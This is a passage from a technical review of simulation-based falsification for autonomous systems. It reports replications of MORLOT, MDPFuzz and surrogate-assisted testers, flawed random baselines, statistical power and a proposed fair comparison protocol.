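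The levitating magnet also has a neural controller, and TuRBO did badly on it. With three parameters, the four versions of TuRBO succeeded in 5–15% of searches, compared with 35% for standard BO. With 12 parameters, they succeeded in 10–25%, while standard BO and the corner-and-random method always succeeded. The failures lie near the ends of the parameter ranges, which TuRBO rarely tests. TuRBO's advantage on the transmission and the five cars therefore depends on where those systems fail, and a tester usually doesn't know where a new policy will fail.

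Dave-2 is most similar to the policies in the driving and manipulation experiments, because it learned from examples and acts on camera images. The drone also uses a camera, but its planner is hand-coded. CRAG's win on Dave-2 shows that a neural surrogate can lose to well-planned coverage. The lane-keeping contest had no uniform random baseline, so it does not show whether any of the tools beat random sampling.

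## Replications and faults in the comparisons

Contest organisers apply the same rules to every tool, but in an ordinary paper a falsifier's developers also set up its random baseline, and a mistake in the baseline can make their method look better. Researchers usually find such mistakes only by rerunning the experiment, which few have done. The replications below concern falsifiers other than BO, but the mistakes they uncovered could occur in any comparison with random sampling.

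### MORLOT and the missing collision sensors

MORLOT, a tool from 2023, uses reinforcement learning to provoke failures while a simulation is running. It was used to test TransFuser, a neural network policy that drives from camera images and laser scans. At each time step, MORLOT picks one of 17 small actions, such as raising the throttle of the vehicle ahead by 0.1, turning a pedestrian slightly or thickening the fog. The aim is to make the car break six requirements: staying in its lane, arriving on time, obeying red lights, and not hitting the vehicle ahead, a pedestrian or a roadside object. MORLOT's developers reported that it clearly beat random sampling, which here means picking every action at random.

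Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems*, reran the comparison on the same three roads. They gave each method 20 searches per road, twice as many as in the original, with four hours per search. In the published code, they found an initially undocumented setting that controls how the program detects failures. With its default value, MORLOT read the simulator's collision sensor record after every step, while the random baseline read it only at the end of a run and so missed everything before the last step.

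For the rest of the run, the baseline relied on computed distances between objects. The program measures these from the centres of the objects' bounding boxes, and at some angles the distance is still slightly above zero when the boxes already overlap. Many of the baseline's collisions therefore never entered its score. The table gives the average number of violations per search:

| Road | MORLOT | Random, sensors on | Random, sensors off |
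|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT appears to find 3.0 to 5.0 times as many violations as the baseline without sensors. With the sensors on, the ratio is between 0.99 and 1.07, and the differences in the number of requirements broken are not statistically significant.

The effect is clearest in collisions with the vehicle ahead. Without sensors, the random baseline recorded none on any road, but with them it averaged 9.2 per search on the left turn. In the developers' original results, random sampling had no such collision in 30 searches. The two evolutionary methods they tested had none either, so those methods probably also ran without sensors.

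Giamattei and colleagues also investigated why MORLOT did no better than chance. MORLOT uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. It identifies a situation by 19 exact numbers, including positions and speeds, so situations almost never recur and the estimates are almost never reused. MORLOT also focuses on whichever unbroken requirement gives the highest reward, and the reward rises as the car gets closer to an object. Because a car always drives fairly close to road signs, much of MORLOT's search was aimed at collisions with roadside objects, which no method ever caused.

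Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, and gave it one requirement at a time. They compared this tester with random sampling, sensors on, in nine cases. The table shows where the number of violations differed significantly:

| Requirement | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hit the vehicle ahead | Network better | Random better | Network better |
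| Stay in lane | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Don't hit the pedestrian | Random better | No clear difference | Random better |

In the two cases where the network beat random sampling, it found about twice as many violations. Random sampling averaged one or fewer per search in those cases. It did best where violations were common, such as the left turn, with about 11 collisions per search. This fits the theory that rare failures leave more room for improvement, but nine cases on three roads are not much evidence. According to the abstract, the new tester outperforms random search, but it did so in only two of the nine cases.

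The left turn also had a misleading margin. The car usually crashed when the vehicle ahead hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and came to rest with its tail in the lane. Random actions mostly cancel out, so they sent that vehicle straight into the obstacle. The network was rewarded for reducing the distance between the two vehicles, so it learned to steer the vehicle ahead closer to the car, which seldom caused a crash.

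Neither tester is a form of BO. Both choose actions during a simulation instead of choosing a scenario beforehand, and neither models the margin and its uncertainty. The comparison matters for BO because of its baseline, where one wrong setting turned a tie into an apparent gain of three to five.

### MDPFuzz and its main feature

MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, keeps a pool of scenarios and makes new ones by small random changes. A changed scenario joins the pool if the policy earns less reward in it than in the original, or if the simulation passes through unfamiliar states. MDPFuzz judges familiarity with two Gaussian mixture models, which describe past states as overlapping clusters. Despite the name, these models are unrelated to Gaussian processes and don't predict failures. Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more failures than the same program without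 these models, but they didn't compare it with a random baseline.

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) reports serious bugs in the published MDPFuzz code. In a task where several agents navigate together, the pool stored a reference to each starting scene instead of a copy. The scene changed as the simulation ran, so the pool filled up with final states in which the agents had already failed or finished. The code included the simpler version for only one of the four tasks. That version still calculated novelty scores it didn't use, which wasted time in a comparison with a time limit.

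After repairs, the simpler version found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four tasks. In those three, it needed less than half of the 12 hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz did. The exception was driving in the CARLA simulator, where each simulation takes so long that MDPFuzz's extra calculations matter less.

Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both versions from scratch and added three tasks and a random baseline. Each method ran 5,000 tests, including the 1,000 random ones that fill the initial pool. Both versions beat random sampling in six of the seven tasks. The simpler version always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz. It found 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 33% more in CARLA. Trying 20 combinations of settings for the mixture models didn't change the conclusion. The replication therefore confirms that changing old scenarios works better than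 drawing new ones at random, but it doesn't show that the novelty models help.

This doesn't contradict the parking results in *DreamTest*, where MDPFuzz did no better than random sampling, because each run there had only 50 tests.

The result on the seventh task, a lunar lander, is harder to explain. All three methods found about the same number of failures, and the researchers don't identify the cause. The task has two scenario parameters, and the policy fails in about 0.5% of scenarios, so 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the failures with four million evenly spaced tests and found them concentrated in certain regions, which should help a search that builds on earlier results. Clustered failures and only two parameters would also suit a GP, which the study didn't include.

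### Two surrogate methods, repeated by their developers

In *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, Nejati, Menghi and colleagues revisited two of their own methods. One, NSGAII-DT, is an evolutionary search that fits a decision tree to its results and continues searching in the regions where the tree predicts failures. The original study tested an emergency-braking system on roads with varying weather and bends. The new one tested an industrial parking system in a scenario where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. The three scenario parameters were the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the moment the pedestrian starts to move.

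| Study | Failures without the tree | Failures with the tree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, emergency braking | 411 | 731 | 1.8 |
| Replication, parking | 639 | 1,733 | 2.7 |

The main result held up on a different system, which is good evidence that the tree improves the evolutionary search. But neither comparison includes random sampling, so the 2.7 figure doesn't measure a gain over random sampling. The original study also found that the tree spread the search results considerably more evenly, while the replication found almost no such advantage. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the measure of evenness, which depends on the number of scenarios in the population, because NSGAII-DT lets that number vary.

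The other method is ARIsTEO, which fits a simple model of the tested system's dynamics. Its developers entered it in the ARCH-COMP contest in 2020, 2021 and 2022 with the same configuration. Most of its results were similar from year to year, but some changed completely once the team corrected its own mistakes:

| Requirement | Successful searches before | After correction | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
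| Gap between the last two cars regularly returns to 8 or more | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | The two cars swapped in the formula, and simulations too short |
| One of the engine fuel-control requirements | 50 of 50 | 0 of 10 | Wrong input range one year, control points in the wrong order the next |
| Levitating magnet, harder version | 50 of 50 | 0 of 10 | Input range of the easier version |
| Steam condenser | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Different simulation length and number of control points |

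In all four rows, at least one year's faulty entry found a failure with its first simulation in every search. When that happens, the base failure rate is probably close to 100% and random sampling would do just as well. A few random tests would have shown that something was wrong.

### Faults that recur

In the MORLOT case, the baseline and the falsifier had unequal failure checks. If the baseline's check catches only a share $s$ of its failures, the falsifier's gain is overstated by a factor of $1/s$. On the straight road, $s$ was $1.70/6.20$, or 27%, so the gain was overstated by a factor of 3.6.

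A flawed failure check can favour the falsifier over random sampling even if both use it. In the original emergency-braking study, some of the supposed failures were cases where a pedestrian walked into the side of the car. Because the falsifier uses the margin to search for cases that count as failures, it may find more of these false failures than random sampling does. For the parking study, the researchers changed the margin so that side impacts no longer counted.

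Tuning can also bias a comparison. Random sampling has nothing to tune except the parameter ranges, but a falsifier may have many settings, and researchers can be tempted to report the best one. Suppose 20 settings of a falsifier all have a true hit rate of 41%, the same as the baseline. If each setting gets 20 searches, the best will succeed in about 12 by chance, an apparent hit rate of 60%. Measuring the chosen setting's hit rate on new searches removes this bias. Poor settings bias the comparison against the falsifier, as when BO uses default length scales that are too short for the number of parameters.

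In some comparisons, only the BO falsifier uses expert knowledge. In the simulated car experiment, for example, BO searched in track-based obstacle coordinates. If such coordinates double the base failure rate, random sampling in them needs half as many tests, so a comparison that uses them only for BO misattributes a twofold gain from the coordinates to the surrogate.

Budgets can also differ in less obvious ways, such as when initial tests aren't counted. If Mazouni and Gotlieb hadn't counted the 1,000 tests that fill the pool, MDPFuzz would have had 6,000 tests against 5,000 for random sampling, a 20% advantage. With 20 uncounted warm-up tests and a nominal budget of 50, the advantage would be 40%. Some published comparisons have larger gaps. *ROBOGATE* apparently compared a uniform sample of 10,000 simulations with a method that used 20,000. A gap can also put the surrogate-based method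 at a disadvantage. In the 2022 contest, ARIsTEO's developers kept the old limit of 300 simulations per search for consistency, although the organisers had lifted it for everyone.

The time spent fitting a model is easy to overlook when the budget is a number of tests. In most of the MDPFuzz tasks, calculating novelty took longer than running the simulations. A time limit includes this computation but makes the result depend on the computer and on how well each program is written. According to *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, most studies of surrogate-based testing report time. One of them estimated it, because running everything on a satellite simulator, at an hour and a half per test, would have taken around 50 years.

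Comparing the methods by number of tests also ignores the time saved by running simulations in parallel. With ten machines, random sampling would take about 19 rounds on average to crash the simulated car, while BO that waits for each result would take 123. Choosing BO's tests in batches would narrow the gap, but a study would have to run it that way to find out how many tests it needs. Parallel simulation is no longer unusual. For example, Drivora, the testing framework by Cheng and colleagues, supports it for 12 driving systems.

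Near-duplicates inflate the number of failures. Both NSGAII-DT studies counted two failures as distinct if they differed in at least one input value, so with continuous parameters, moving a pedestrian by a centimetre is enough. The researchers acknowledge this and discuss a stricter rule, which requires several parameters to differ by more than a set threshold. However, the tester has to set that threshold and could pick one that favours a particular method.

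The effect may be present in the MDPFuzz replication too. In CARLA and the joint navigation task, random sampling found fewer failures than the other two methods, but its failures seemed to cover a wider range, while theirs formed tight clusters. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues argue in *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing* that testers should look for a variety of failures as well as a large number. They use quality-diversity search, the family of evolutionary methods that includes MAP-Elites.

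### How many searches a comparison needs

Most studies repeat each search too few times to detect a moderate difference. The papers that *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* reviews on this point used 10 to 30 repetitions, and Mazouni and Gotlieb used three to five.

The usual standard has two parts. If the methods are equally good, the test should wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. If they really differ by the stated amount, it should detect this 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. For true hit rates $h_1$ and $h_2$, the number of independent searches needed per method is approximately

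$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[h_1(1-h_1) + h_2(1-h_2)\bigr]}{(h_1 - h_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Take hit rates of 41% and 55%, which are roughly those of GP-UCB and BASINLENS in the search for a world model's forecast errors. The bracket is $0.242 + 0.248 = 0.49$ and the squared difference is $0.14^2 = 0.0196$, so

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.49}{0.0196} = 196$$

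That experiment had 64 searches per method. If the true hit rates are 41% and 55%, 64 independent searches have only about a 36% chance of producing a significant result, and 20 searches have about a 14% chance. Halving the difference between the methods roughly quadruples the number of searches:

| True hit rates | Searches needed per method |
|---|---|
| 41% and 48% | 790 |
| 41% and 55% | 196 |
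| 41% and 69% | 46 |
| 41% and 83% | 17 |

Studies with 20 searches per method can therefore detect only very large differences in hit rate. "No significant difference" in such a study is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. Likewise, if a method fails in every one of a small number of searches, that is weak evidence that it cannot succeed. ARIsTEO found a violation of one of the transmission requirements in 3 of 50 searches in 2021 and in none of ten in 2022. With a true hit rate of 6%, all ten searches would fail more than half the time, so the hit rate could have been the same in both years.

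Tests to first failure make better use of each search, because they also record how quickly it succeeded. If search lengths vary as much as they do in random sampling, and every search continues until it finds a failure, detecting a ratio $r$ between two averages takes about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

searches per method. This is 33 if one method needs half as many tests as the other. For the car's averages of 182 and 123, the ratio is 1.48 and $n$ is 102, while the actual experiment had 20.

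Slow simulations make repeated searches time-consuming. With 20 searches per method, the pedestrian comparison on the left turn narrowly missed statistical significance. Giamattei and colleagues calculated that they would need about 140 per method to settle it. At four hours each, the 280 searches for both methods would take 47 days on one machine.

### A fair protocol

The following procedure avoids these faults:

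1. Use one program to define the parameter ranges, run the simulations and decide what counts as a failure, and have every method call it. Replay the reported failures and look at some of them, since a replay alone won't reveal a mistake in the requirement.
2. Run random sampling first, ideally until it has found ten or more failures, and report the base failure rate $p$ and the ceiling $1/p$. If nearly every test fails, check the requirement for errors. If the requirement is right, compare the methods on something other than speed.
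3. Let random sampling use the same coordinates as the falsifier and the same prior knowledge about where failures lie. Add a low-discrepancy baseline, and also the falsifier without its surrogate, because much of the gain may come from the rest of the search.
4. Tune all methods on separate problems with the same number of simulations, then fix the settings before the comparison starts.
5. Count every simulation, including the warm-up. Report clock time on the same hardware as well, once with a single machine and once with as many as a tester would normally use.
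6. Choose the main score in advance. For first failures, include the unsuccessful searches. For collections of failures, fix the rule for distinct ones before seeing any results.
7. Calculate the number of searches from the smallest difference that would matter to a tester, and report all of them. Starting both methods from the same random scenarios in each pair of searches can reduce the number needed, provided the analysis compares them pair by pair.
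8. Publish the code and the result of every simulation. Giamattei and colleagues found the sensor setting by reading MORLOT's code, and Mazouni and Gotlieb found the faulty pool in the same way.

For the simulated car, running about 100 searches with random sampling and another 100 with BO would take about 30,500 simulations. At one minute per simulation, that is three weeks on one machine. Because the searches are independent, 20 machines could finish them in a little over a day, even if each BO search ran only one simulation at a time.
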